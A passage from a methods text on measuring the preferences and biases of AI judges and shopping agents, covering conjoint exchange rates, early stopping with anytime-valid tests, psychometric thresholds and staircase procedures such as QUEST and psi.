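Dividing the AMCE for a list by the AMCE for an error gives 0.65 (ignoring the sign), close to the true exchange rate of 0.67. This ratio becomes inaccurate when features have strong effects. No AMCE can exceed 0.5 in this design, because half the time the competing answer has the same feature, so the feature can't affect which answer is chosen. Part-worths of 4 and 8 would both produce AMCEs just under 0.5, although one is twice the other. Wang and colleagues therefore caution that differences between AMCEs are not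 rates of substitution.

### What shopping agents buy

The large conjoint study closest to AI judging is about how AI agents choose products. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had AI agents buy things in it. Each agent saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and was told to choose one for a typical person who had given no particular requirements. The study covered eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, with 500 random scenarios in each.

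Each scenario shuffled the products. One to four of them got a "Sponsored" tag, another got an "Overall Pick" tag, and a third kind of tag announced that only a few were left. The researchers also multiplied each price by a random factor, typically within about 30% of 1, and randomly changed the ratings and the numbers of reviews. They fitted this conditional logit model to about 3,800 to 3,950 choices per agent:

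U = position + tags + β₁ ln(price) + β₂ rating + β₃ ln(reviews) + product + ε

The "product" term captures whatever makes one brand of toothpaste more attractive than another in every scenario. Because the model uses the logarithm of price, multiplying the price by exp(−β/β₁) cancels a feature with part-worth β. For Claude Sonnet 4, the Overall Pick tag had a part-worth of 1.060 and β₁ was −1.623, so the multiple is exp(0.653), or 1.92. A seller whose product gained the tag could therefore charge 92% more for it without making it less attractive.

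The table gives the part-worths from August 2025, with the cancelling price change in brackets. All three models date from 2025.

| Change to a listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | +1.22 (+113%) | +1.05 (+91%) | +0.34 (+17%) |
| "Overall Pick" tag | +1.06 (+92%) | +0.80 (+65%) | +1.90 (+138%) |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | +0.49 (+35%) | +0.83 (+67%) | +0.54 (+28%) |
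| Twice as many reviews | +0.29 (+19%) | +0.51 (+37%) | +0.35 (+17%) |
| "Sponsored" tag | −0.14 (−8%) | −0.25 (−14%) | −0.26 (−11%) |
| Scarcity tag | −0.08 (−5%, not significant) | −0.11 (−6%, not significant) | −0.34 (−15%) |

Almost all the effects had the same direction across agents, but their sizes differed. The agents also favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the leftmost, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right.

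The largest price figures should be treated with some caution. The random price factors had a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, so only about one price in a hundred was more than double its original value. The estimate that the top row is worth a 113% price rise therefore depends mostly on the assumed logarithmic curve and very little on choices agents made at such prices.

The exchange rates also varied with the set-up. Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the products in a structured text list, and then with prompts that told the agent to ignore position or said that the user was price sensitive. Their coefficients imply that the Overall Pick tag was worth a price rise of about 65% to GPT-4.1 on the web page and 178% in the text list. On the web page, this fell to about 1% when the prompt mentioned price sensitivity. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 to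 ignore position did not significantly change their position effects on the web page. The tag's worth to Gemini 2.5 Flash also changed over time, rising from 138% to about 205% by late September 2025, although the prompt and model name stayed the same.

A separate test shows that part-worths can predict poorly when the choice is set up differently. The researchers offered eight listings that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. The fitted model predicts that Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the cheaper one about 13% of the time, barely more than the one in eight expected by chance. Claude picked it 99.5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 90.7% of the time. A tiny price gap can decide a choice between otherwise identical listings but have little effect when many attributes vary at once, as they did in the 500 random scenarios. The part-worths therefore describe choices in scenarios like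 those, a limitation that a later section takes up.

In a final experiment, GPT-4.1 rewrote the title of one product in each category to appeal to the agents, without inventing features. On average, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the individual changes were not statistically significant, but some were large, including a gain of 21.8 points for a mouse pad. Like a comparison of two whole answers, this experiment shows that the wording affected the choice but doesn't identify which words were responsible.

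In a later poster, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report effects in the same directions for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview (all 2025). The MIT Media Lab ran over 80,000 experiments on 17 shopping agents and found that order, ratings, prices and nudges strongly affected the agents' choices, while people were far less sensitive to these factors. It also found that a stated preference such as a tight budget worked almost like a hard rule, which fits the effect of the price-sensitive prompt. Showing eight products on one screen leaves out the search that comes before a choice. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, observed five models over 7,000 sessions and found that the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the ranking.

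All these agents judged products, and the design is easier to run on products than on answers. A script can change a price without changing anything else on the page. Price is also a natural unit for measuring the value of every other feature. In a study of answers, accuracy would have to be the unit, but factual errors come in whole numbers and some are much worse than others. An experimenter who reports that a list is worth 67% of an error should say which errors the answers contained.

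### Measuring the exchange rate directly

The shopping exchange rates came from a fitted curve, but Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured theirs without one in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed an agent two matched products, added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one, and raised that product's price in steps until the agent chose it only half the time. They call the extra price at that point the cue's price-equivalent. The audit tested seven AI models on headphones and coffee machines over 113,472 trials, with GPT-4o (2024) as the reference model for the full set of cues.

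At equal prices, six kinds of cue each won at least 95% of the choices, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, a difference that choice rates alone would not show. The two measures could even rank a pair of cues in opposite orders. One cue told the agent that 9 out of 10 buyers keep a product, while the rival's description mentioned that 1 in 10 return it. This cue won fewer choices at equal prices than a scarcity claim did, yet it had one of the highest price-equivalents. Choice rates can also hide differences in strength when an AI judge compares answers. If flattery and bold text both win nearly every contest between correct answers, the experimenter can compare their strength by adding errors to the flattering or bolded version.

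A 50% share doesn't always mean that the agent is indifferent. Suppose a cue is worth 10% of the price to an agent, being listed first is worth another 4%, and the agent follows these values exactly, with no randomness. Up to a premium of 6%, it buys the product with the cue in either position. Between 6% and 14%, it buys that product only when it comes first, so under balanced ordering the product's share is 50% across that range. Above 14%, it never buys it. Buecheler and colleagues define the price-equivalent as the smallest premium at which the share falls to half, which here gives 6% although the cue is worth 10%. They describe their figure as a threshold under balanced ordering and warn against reading it as individual indifference. Plotting the two orders separately would show that the agent switches at 6% in one and 14% in the other.

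### What an average can hide

An AMCE depends on the mix of answers as well as the judge. Weon and Kang's reward model, DeBERTa-v3-base (2023), gave almost twice as many points for comments in broken code as in correct code. The average effect was 0.12 in their data, where half the programs were broken, but it would have been 0.09 with a tenth broken and 0.15 with nine tenths broken. Each figure is correct for its mix, so the experimenter should choose a mix that resembles the answers the judge will evaluate in use. A strong model's answers may contain few errors, whereas a design that draws levels evenly puts an error in half the answers.

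The mix of features in the answers affects the AMCE even if no features interact. If all the answers in the invented table were correct, the AMCE for lists would rise from 0.164 to 0.188, while the part-worth would still be 0.8. The AMCE would rise because errors would no longer determine some of the choices.

An AMCE can also have the opposite sign to the effect on most prompts. Suppose including a list in an answer changes a judge's probability of choosing it by +0.1 on one prompt, +0.1 on a second and −0.5 on a third. The average is −0.1, although the list helps on two of the prompts. Scott Abramson and colleagues raised this objection in 2022 about surveys of voters. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, the AMCE combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity, so its sign can differ from what the majority prefers. The same objection applies to marginal means.

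Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, writing with Kirk Bansak, replied that the AMCE should reflect how strongly voters hold their preferences. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so a voter with a weak preference on one issue will often choose based on another, and the AMCE gives the effect of a feature on a candidate's expected share of the vote. Both sides are right, but about different questions. A developer who wants to know how often a judge will pick answers with lists needs the average, while one who claims that the judge prefers lists should also report the share of prompts on which it does.

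That share is easier to estimate for a machine than for a person, who will rarely sit through enough comparisons to reveal an individual preference, but it still takes a lot of data. Suppose the experimenter runs 100 comparisons on one prompt and tracks one answer in each, with a list in half of the tracked answers. The standard error of the list's effect on that prompt is about 0.1, so if the true effect were +0.1, the estimate would be negative about one time in six. A count of prompts with positive estimates would therefore reflect noise as well as real differences between prompts.

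### Stopping when the answer is clear

Each verdict costs little, so an experimenter can easily keep adding questions until an effect becomes statistically significant. This invalidates an ordinary test, whose 5% error rate holds only if the experimenter tests once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If the experimenter tests often enough, a judge that is indifferent to lists will eventually appear to prefer them. Molitor and colleagues adapt anytime-valid inference, a family of methods that let the experimenter check the results after every new question without invalidating the test.

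The simplest version keeps a running measure of evidence. Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether an invented judge picks the version with a list more than half the time. The evidence starts at 1. After each new question, the experimenter multiplies it by 1.2 if the judge picked the list and by 0.8 if it didn't. These are the ratios of the two outcomes' probabilities under a 60% preference to their probabilities under no preference. If the judge has no preference, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that

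P(the evidence ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 5% the threshold is 20, and the experimenter can stop as soon as the evidence reaches it. After 100 questions, reaching the threshold requires at least 63 choices of the list. A conventional one-sided test planned for exactly 100 questions would require 59, so the test that allows early stopping is slightly less sensitive at any fixed number of questions.

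An AMCE isn't a single probability, like a coin's chance of landing heads, so Molitor and colleagues use a large-sample approximation for it. They also replace the confidence interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The experimenter might stop when the effects of interest differ clearly from zero, when the intervals are narrow enough, or both. Requiring narrow intervals is safer, because an effect that has only just become significant is often badly estimated. Across common conjoint settings, the chance of stopping early was often above 50%, and the average reduction in sample size often exceeded 25% of the planned sample.

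Molitor and colleagues treat respondents as the independent units, but for a single judge the units should be questions. Repeating a question would make the evidence look stronger without adding any, for the reasons given earlier. Stopping early therefore saves mainly the cost of writing and checking new answers, which is usually higher than the cost of the verdicts. The experimenter should also randomize the order of the questions beforehand, because an early stop might otherwise leave a sample made up mostly of easy ones.

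### A judge to measure, or a substitute for people

Researchers also give conjoint tasks to language models to predict how people would respond. Such a synthetic respondent is useful only if its choices match those of the people it stands in for. In a study of an AI judge, researchers want to explain the model's own choices, which can't be wrong as a measure of its preferences.

The evidence that models choose as people do is weak. Hung and colleagues replicated six published political science studies, covering 13 experimental set-ups, with four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B) and one from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). They gave each synthetic respondent a real participant's demographic details and the same profiles to choose between. The models often came close to people's overall rates of choosing each level and sometimes got the direction of an effect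 right. They did poorly on the size of effects, differences between groups and individual choices, and results varied from model to model. Hung and colleagues treat this performance as an upper bound because the original studies are well known and may have been in the training data. However, they left out the most advanced models of the time, partly because of cost, so newer ones might do better.

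A comparison with people is still useful if a judge is meant to grade as people would. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 206 short stories from 24 cognitive science papers about who caused an outcome or whether an action was morally permissible. They asked 25 people and a range of language models about each story, then sorted the replies into yes, no and ambiguous. GPT-4 (2023), the best model in the main comparison, matched the human verdict on 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the moral ones. They also calculated AMCEs for people and models, using factors such as whether a harm was avoidable. Newer models tended to agree with people more often, but they weighed the factors quite differently from people. An AI judge could likewise agree with human graders on most answers while giving much more weight to lists than they do, and the agreement rate alone would not reveal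 this.

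## Graded features, thresholds and staircase procedures

Buecheler and colleagues measured what a cue was worth by raising a product's price until the agent chose it half the time. The same approach works for any feature that varies in amount, such as the number of factual errors in an answer. Testing several amounts gives what psychologists call a psychometric function, a curve that relates the amount of a feature to the probability of a given verdict. The curve shows the amount at which the judge's preference switches and how sharply it switches.

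### The four parameters

Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process*, give the usual form:

Ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x; α, β)

Here x is the amount of the feature, F is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and the other symbols are parameters.

| Parameter | What it sets | What it means for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| α | The curve's position | The amount at which the judge's preference turns |
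| β | Its steepness | How much one more unit changes the verdicts |
| γ, the guessing rate | The floor | The share of contests an answer wins however bad it gets |
| λ, the lapse rate | The gap between the ceiling and 100% | The share it loses however good it gets |

The floor, γ, depends on the task. If the judge has to find the correct one of two answers, guessing succeeds half the time, so γ is about 0.5. If the judge only states a preference, the curve can fall to zero. People rarely reach the ideal floor and ceiling. Treutwein (1995), in *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures*, shows data from a task in which the observer had to say which of nine displays contained a brief interruption. Guessing should succeed 11% of the time, and the measured floor was 9.4%. Even when the interruption was long enough to be obvious, the observer missed it 2.4% of the time.

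The rate at which an AI judge picks an answer can have a floor above 0% and a ceiling below 100%, even though the judge doesn't lose concentration as people do. Suppose it ignores the content of 20% of pairs and picks whichever answer comes first. If the order is random, this raises the floor by 10 percentage points and lowers the ceiling by 10.

The S shape of the psychometric curve is an assumption. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, derives it for a decision-maker who must spend effort to tell nearby amounts apart, but a language model may not behave that way.

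*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) fits similar curves to AI judges, with a separate slope and thresholds for each version of the judge's prompt. Each threshold is the level of quality at which the judge starts giving a certain score or higher. The paper infers this quality from the scores, whereas in a psychophysical experiment the experimenter sets the amount on the horizontal axis.

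### How many errors is a list worth?

Suppose an invented judge compares a list-formatted answer that contains x errors with a plain, correct one. The list-formatted answer wins with probability

P(x) = sigmoid(1.2 − 0.8x)

This curve is the general formula with α = 1.5, a slope of 0.8 per error, and γ and λ both zero. It falls as x increases because each error makes the answer less likely to win.

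| Errors in the list-formatted answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it wins | 77% | 60% | 40% | 23% | 12% | 6% |

The point of subjective equality is the amount at which the judge chooses each answer half the time. The sigmoid equals 50% when its argument is zero, so 1.2 − 0.8x = 0 and x = 1.5. For this judge, a list makes up for one and a half errors. This matches the exchange rate from the conjoint model because 1.2 and 0.8 are the part-worths of a list and an error.

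To find any other point, set the argument equal to the log-odds of the target probability p and solve for x:

x = (1.2 − ln(p / (1 − p))) / 0.8

At 75% the log-odds are ln 3, or 1.10, which gives x = 0.13. At 25% they are −1.10, which gives x = 2.87. These points are 2.75 errors apart. Liang and Acuna call this distance the just-noticeable difference, though many psychologists use the term for half of it. A judge with the same point of subjective equality and a distance of 0.5 would switch almost completely between one error and two.

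The judge favours the list-formatted answer when it has one error and the plain answer when the list-formatted one has two. Errors are counted in whole numbers, so the 1.5 comes from drawing a smooth curve between these results. The decimal is useful for comparing judges, but an experimenter describing a single judge could just say that its preference switches between one error and two. Likewise, the 75% point of 0.13 means little more than that the list-formatted answer wins about three quarters of the time when both answers are correct.

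The design also can't reveal the ceiling, because the list-formatted answer can't have fewer than zero errors. To measure the upper part of the curve, the experimenter has to put errors into the plain answer instead. x is then the list-formatted answer's error count minus the plain answer's. If the plain answer has three errors and the list-formatted one has none, x = −3, and the formula predicts that the list-formatted answer wins 97% of the time. If it wins only 90%, λ is probably not zero.

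Ignoring the floor can shift the estimate. Suppose that on a tenth of questions the judge never checks the facts and always picks the list-formatted answer. Then γ is 0.1 and the win rate reaches 50% at 1.78 errors instead of 1.5, although the judge treats errors on the other questions as before. The floor is worth reporting separately because on those questions the list-formatted answer wins however many errors it contains. When the floor rises and the ceiling falls by the same amount, as happens with a judge that sometimes picks by position, the 50% point stays at 1.5 and the curve becomes shallower.

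### Fixed amounts

The oldest way to measure such a curve is Fechner's method of constant stimuli. The experimenter fixes the amounts in advance and tests each one many times. For the invented judge, that might mean 40 questions at each of six levels, from zero errors to five, for a total of 240 comparisons.

Treutwein says the method's main weakness is that it wastes trials, because many fall far from the threshold, where the observer's reply is nearly certain. The information that one verdict gives about a logistic curve's position is proportional to P(1 − P). This is 0.25 at the point of subjective equality and 0.054 at five errors, so a comparison with five errors gives about a fifth as much information.

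*On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing* (Kim, Ahn and Min, 2025) proves that always asking the most informative question is the best strategy in the long run. The proof assumes that the response curve always rises and that its shape is known. An experimenter testing a new judge knows neither the curve's shape nor which questions are most informative.

### How a staircase finds the threshold

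A staircase uses each verdict to choose the next amount. The simplest rule for the invented judge is to add an error whenever the list-formatted answer wins and remove one whenever it loses. If it wins with probability P, the expected change in the number of errors is

P × (+1) + (1 − P) × (−1) = 2P − 1

The expected change is zero only when P is 50%. It is +0.2 at one error and −0.76 at four errors. The rule therefore moves the number of errors towards 1.5 from either side, and the number then fluctuates around that point.

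Psychologists call this rule one-up one-down. A step down makes the task harder and a step up makes it easier. Here, adding an error is a step down because it makes it harder for the list-formatted answer to win.

A two-down one-up staircase adds an error only after two wins in a row at the same level, and removes one after any loss. The probability of two wins in a row is P², and the probability of a loss before then is 1 − P². These are equal when P² = ½, so the staircase settles where P = 70.7%, which for the invented judge is at 0.4 errors. Requiring three wins in a row gives P³ = ½, or P = 79.4%. This judge's win rate is only 77% even with no errors, so the staircase would spend much of its time stuck at zero errors.

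A weighted staircase can target other points by using different step sizes after wins and losses. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) explains this with the same argument about the expected step. To find the 25% point, the experimenter would add three errors after a win and remove one after a loss, because the expected steps balance at a 25% win rate (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1).

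The response rate a staircase should target depends on the question. For a preference, the target is 50%. But if the judge has to find the one flawed answer in a pair, it would score 50% by guessing, so a one-up one-down staircase would converge on errors too small to notice. The driving-simulator study used a simple staircase of this kind, and the paper acknowledges that the procedure settles at chance performance.

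### A run of twelve trials

This invented run starts at four errors and uses the one-up one-down rule, with a new question for every trial.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Winner | Plain | Plain | Plain | List | Plain | List | List | Plain | Plain | List | List | Plain |
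| Reversal | | | | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes | | Yes | | Yes |

A reversal is a trial at which the staircase changes direction. This staircase has six reversals, at 1, 2, 1, 3, 1 and 3 errors. Experimenters usually discard the early ones, which still depend on the starting point, and average the rest. The last four average 2.0, half an error above the true value.

Averaging reversals ignores most of the verdicts. Fitting the curve to all twelve, with the slope fixed at its true value, gives a threshold of 1.7 errors. Even this estimate has a standard error of about 0.8, so twelve verdicts are too few to report a threshold.

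A longer staircase saves more trials when the experimenter is less able to choose good fixed amounts in advance. In the long run, this staircase would place 62% of its trials at one or two errors, compared with 33% for an even spread over zero to five. About 170 staircase trials would then locate the point of subjective equality as precisely as 240 evenly spread ones. If the experimenter had no idea where the threshold was and spread the trials over zero to twenty errors, the staircase would need less than a quarter as many trials for the same precision.

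### QUEST and the psi method

Bayesian methods use all the verdicts so far to choose the next trial. *Quest* (Watson and Pelli, 1983) introduced the best known of these methods. The experimenter begins by assigning a probability to each possible threshold. After each verdict, the program multiplies each probability by how likely that verdict would be if that threshold were the true one, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. It runs the next trial at the threshold that is now most probable.

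Suppose the candidate thresholds for the invented judge are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 errors, all equally probable at first, and the experimenter knows the slope. A list-formatted answer with two errors then wins. The probability of that result is 23% if the threshold is 0.5, 40% if it is 1.5 and 60% if it is 2.5, so the probability of 2.5 rises from 33% to 49% and that of 0.5 falls to 19%. QUEST would next test an answer with two or three errors, the whole numbers nearest to 2.5, which is now the most probable threshold.

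The original QUEST estimates only the threshold and needs a value for the slope. The psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler published in 1999, estimates both. Before each trial, it calculates how uncertain the estimates would be after a win and after a loss at each available amount, then chooses the amount with the lowest expected uncertainty. It places some trials away from the threshold, where the slope is easier to estimate.

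The Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method* describes psi-marginal, a refinement of the psi method that can treat parameters such as the lapse rate as nuisance parameters. It allows for uncertainty about them but uses trials to estimate them only when that helps to locate the threshold. Watson's *QUEST+* extends QUEST to slopes, lapses, category ratings and Thurstone scaling of paired comparisons, all of which could be useful for testing a judge.

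Estimating more parameters takes more data. *Fitting the psychometric function* notes that a fit with more free parameters generally matches the data more closely but converges less reliably, especially with small datasets.

*Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods on simulated observers with known thresholds, using 60 to 120 trials. When the observer's performance rose steadily with the stimulus, all the Bayesian methods had a median bias below 1%, while constant stimuli had a bias above 3.5% and much more scatter. With 120 trials, psi-marginal was 3.6 times as precise as constant stimuli. The comparison slightly disadvantaged constant stimuli, because the analysis assumed a lapse rate of 1.75% when the true rates ranged from 0.5% to 3.5%. The researchers say letting the rate vary would have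 reduced the bias.

### What adaptive allocation saved on language models

The best evidence on how many runs adaptive testing saves with real language models, rather than simulated observers, comes from a related problem, in which the experimenter chooses which prompt to run again instead of which amount of a feature to test. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number of prompts on which a model passes more often than a target rate. Its program keeps a probability distribution for each prompt's pass rate, and next runs the prompt whose result should most reduce the uncertainty in that number.

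They compared this with running all the prompts in rotation. The saving is the share of runs the program avoided while matching the accuracy rotation reached with its full budget.

| Benchmark | What counts as a pass | Target rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | The judge, GPT-4.1-mini (2025), prefers an answer by GPT-4o-mini (2024) to one by GPT-4.1-nano (2025) | 75% | 48% |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.4-mini (2026) completes a simulated household task | 90% | 47% |
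| GAIA | GPT-5.4-nano (2026) answers a web research question correctly | 90% | 40% |
| JailbreakBench | GPT-4o-mini (2024) refuses a harmful request | 95% | 0% |

The program saved no runs on JailbreakBench because GPT-4o-mini refused nearly every request nearly every time. Confirming a refusal rate above 95% takes many runs per prompt, and no prompt needed many more than the others. At targets of 80% or lower, a few refusals were enough to show that most prompts met the target, and the saving rose to between 54% and 84%. A staircase, similarly, can save trials only if some amounts of the feature are more informative than others.

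In an extension with ordinal scores, Kher and colleagues tested two AI judges in 2026, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The judges rated 100 answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the program counted the answers that each judge would rate 5 more than 75% of the time. The researchers drew simulated verdicts from the probabilities the judges gave each score, so they knew the true count. A flexible model of the scores needed 81% to 88% fewer verdicts than rotation did.

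A stricter statistical model failed on Gemma-4-31B because it assumed that each answer's scores cluster around one typical value. For some answers, Gemma put most of its probability on the two ends of the scale. Adaptive sampling then concentrated on these answers, and the model's intervals narrowed around the wrong count. Its 90% intervals contained the true count in only 13% to 23% of runs. QUEST and psi assume a particular curve, so they could fail in the same way with a judge that doesn't fit it.

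### What multimodal models notice

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, measured thresholds for 20 models that accept images as well as text. They took about 21,600 images and changed each one in graded steps, for example by blurring it, altering its contrast or adding a watermark, which gave 489,000 test images. They then showed a model the original next to each altered version, starting with the smallest change, and asked if it noticed a difference. The threshold was the first of three consecutive levels at which the model's answer was yes. A second program rejected replies whose explanation contradicted the verdict.

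This is an ascending search, like Fechner's method of limits, rather than a staircase, because the amount of change never goes back down after a yes. The table gives average thresholds on a scale of 50 levels (100 for JPEG compression). A lower threshold means that a smaller change was enough.

| Change | People | GPT-4o (November 2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
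| Blur | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 2.37 |
| Brightness | 8.91 | 20.26 | 19.66 | 40.95 |
| Contrast | 3.42 | 14.96 | 15.57 | 36.39 |
| JPEG compression | 52.68 | 41.28 | 44.38 | 96.58 |
| Text watermark | 1.73 | 25.15 | 20.37 | 29.89 |
| Camera angle | 1.13 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 9.00 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models fell far short of people, which is clearly true for watermarks and contrast. But the best models matched people on blur and reported JPEG compression at lower levels than people did.

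The comparison is not entirely fair to the models. The 12 human participants looked for the level at which the image seemed to flicker, whereas the models answered questions about a pair of still images. Invalid replies also raise the thresholds of weaker models for reasons unrelated to vision. For several small models, more than 80% of replies were invalid, mostly because they were incomplete.

A low threshold is ambiguous too. The search compares the original only with altered images, so a model that tends to answer yes will appear sensitive to small changes. In a pilot test, Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported a difference for 75% of the smallest contrast changes, which were too slight for people to see. Yet its contrast threshold in the main study was 36 levels out of 50, so the two results seem unlikely to measure the same ability. The next section separates the ability to tell cases apart from the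 tendency to answer yes.

Four models had lower thresholds when the prompt named the kind of change to look for. On average, the threshold fell by 38% for blur and by 68% for banding (visible stripes in what should be a smooth gradient). Asking an AI judge to check for factual errors should likewise produce a different threshold from asking which answer is better.

### Where staircases fail on judges

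As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a staircase procedure on an AI judge, so using one this way is still a proposal. Several of the procedure's assumptions are doubtful for a language model.

**Deterministic verdicts.** A staircase is designed for comparisons that can come out either way when repeated. If a judge always gives the same verdict on a pair, its curve for one question drops from 100% to 0% in a single step. A staircase on that question would alternate indefinitely between, say, two errors and three. The reversals would average 2.5 with almost no scatter, which the experimenter could mistake for precision. Repeatedly halving the range is quicker. With versions containing one to seven errors, the experimenter tries four first, then two or six, and finds the switching point in three comparisons.

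Judges are rarely perfectly consistent, even at temperature zero, so it makes sense to repeat the comparisons near the switching point. Yagubyan found that a majority verdict improves little beyond about 20 runs.

Using a new question for each trial makes the verdicts random again, but it changes what the curve means. The invented curve, sigmoid(1.2 − 0.8x), could describe a judge that has the same threshold of 1.5 errors on every question but whose verdicts vary between runs, or one whose verdicts are consistent but whose threshold differs by question. Both would produce the same staircase, and only repeated runs of the same questions could tell them apart.

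The average threshold may not describe any of the prompts. Suppose a judge switches its preference between zero and one error on every mathematics question, and between four and five errors on every creative writing question. With equal numbers of each, the list-formatted answer wins half the time at every level from one error to four. The staircase's expected step is zero there, so it wanders through that range and might return an estimate of 2.5. Running a separate staircase for each kind of prompt would avoid this, as long as the experimenter knows which kinds matter.

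A staircase requires a monotonic win rate, meaning one that moves in only one direction as the amount of a feature increases. This is probably true for errors but might not be for length. Suppose a judge prefers a 300-word answer to a rival but prefers the rival when the answer has 100 or 600 words. The win rate then crosses 50% twice, and a rule that lengthens the answer after each loss works only at the crossing between 100 and 300 words. If the staircase starts at 600 words, the answer will lose, be made longer, and lose again.

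Bayesian methods have the same problem. When Chopin and colleagues simulated observers whose performance rose and then fell, every method that assumed a steady rise gave a median bias above 4,000%, even with 120 trials. Allowing for a fall brought the bias below 5%. With 120 trials, psi-marginal performed no worse when it allowed for a fall but the observer's performance never fell.

The simulations also included observers who answered at random. When the analysis allowed for a falling response curve, the method of constant stimuli produced a measurable threshold for more than half of these observers, while psi-marginal did so about 4% of the time with 60 trials and 0.15% with 120. A judge that picks purely by position looks like a random responder once the experimenter randomises the order, so either method might assign it a meaningless threshold.

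There is some evidence that AI models respond non-monotonically to graded changes. Chen and colleagues examined the parts of multimodal models that convert images into numbers, and found that the output for a level-10 contrast change was slightly closer to the original image's output than the output for a level-5 change was. The difference was about half a percent, so it may not affect the models' replies much, but the replies also changed irregularly as the distortion increased.

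Treutwein restricts adaptive procedures to stimuli that vary along a single continuous dimension, which excludes cases like the similarity of words. The number of errors in an answer only partly meets this condition, because going from no errors to one may matter more than going from three to four, and some errors are much worse than others. If the experimenter always adds the mildest error first, the measured threshold will be higher than if the worst comes first. Drawing the errors at random from a checked pool for each question makes "two errors" mean roughly the same thing throughout, though the threshold is still specific to that pool.

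**Dependence between trials.** *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) reports that when a judge assesses several items in one context, its earlier verdicts affect later ones. This would be a particular problem for a staircase, because earlier verdicts already determine which amount comes next. If one verdict for the list makes another more likely, the staircase will overshoot the threshold. Each trial therefore needs a separate call to the judge, as in a conjoint experiment.

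### Reward models need no staircase

A reward model usually gives the same answer the same score every time, so the experimenter can score the plain answer and each version of the list-formatted answer once, then calculate the differences. In a hypothetical example, the list-formatted answer leads by 0.9 points with no errors and by 0.5 with one, but trails by 0.1 with two and by 0.3 with three. Linear interpolation between one and two errors shows that the two answers would score equally at 1 + 0.5/0.6, or about 1.8 errors.

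Scoring every level takes five scores per question and gives the whole curve, including any reversal in direction. A staircase on the same model would record each gap only as a win or a loss and discard its size. The full curves also give a separate crossing point for each question, so the experimenter can report how widely these points vary. If a curve crosses zero more than once, there is no single threshold, and the result to report is the curve itself.

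A binary search still makes sense if writing the versions is expensive. It finds the switching point among seven error levels with three rewritten answers per question instead of seven. However, the experimenter has to assume that the score never rises as errors are added, an assumption that scoring all seven versions would test.

The same argument applies to AI judges whose token probabilities are available. If the judge gives the list-formatted answer a 60% probability of winning, the experimenter can record that number directly instead of estimating it from many repeated comparisons. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the probability depends on that reasoning, which can vary between runs, so the experimenter would have to average over several runs.

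### A proposed procedure

For a judge that returns only choices, it seems best to start with fixed levels of the feature. Testing zero to five errors on 30 questions takes 180 comparisons, or 360 if each pair appears in both orders. The results show whether the win rate falls steadily, whether it crosses 50% within the range, and whether the pattern differs for some kinds of prompt. In many studies the experimenter could then add more questions at the same levels instead of running a staircase. A staircase would need only about 30% fewer comparisons for the invented judge, and the calls are cheap.

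A staircase is worth considering when people have to check every rewritten answer, or when the range is wide and unfamiliar. The experimenter could then write each version only when the staircase reaches that level. Kamatani, Kabe and colleagues (2026), in *Transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation modulates auditory-evoked responses and conflict adaptation*, used a sensible arrangement to measure how well people detect small changes in tilt and pitch. They ran QUEST-type staircases in pairs, one starting from a large difference and one from a small one, and fitted a single curve to all the trials, 160 for tilt and 120 for pitch.

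With a judge, one staircase could start at no errors and the other at five. Each trial should use a new question and a separate call. If the staircases settle at different numbers of errors, the curve may cross 50% more than once or have a flat stretch in the middle. If the judge has a strong position bias, each staircase also needs a separate run for each presentation order. A bias of 0.4 in log-odds would move the invented judge's threshold to 2.0 errors when the list-formatted answer comes first and to 1.0 when it comes second. Mixing the orders would still give a threshold of about 1.5, but the fitted curve would be too shallow.

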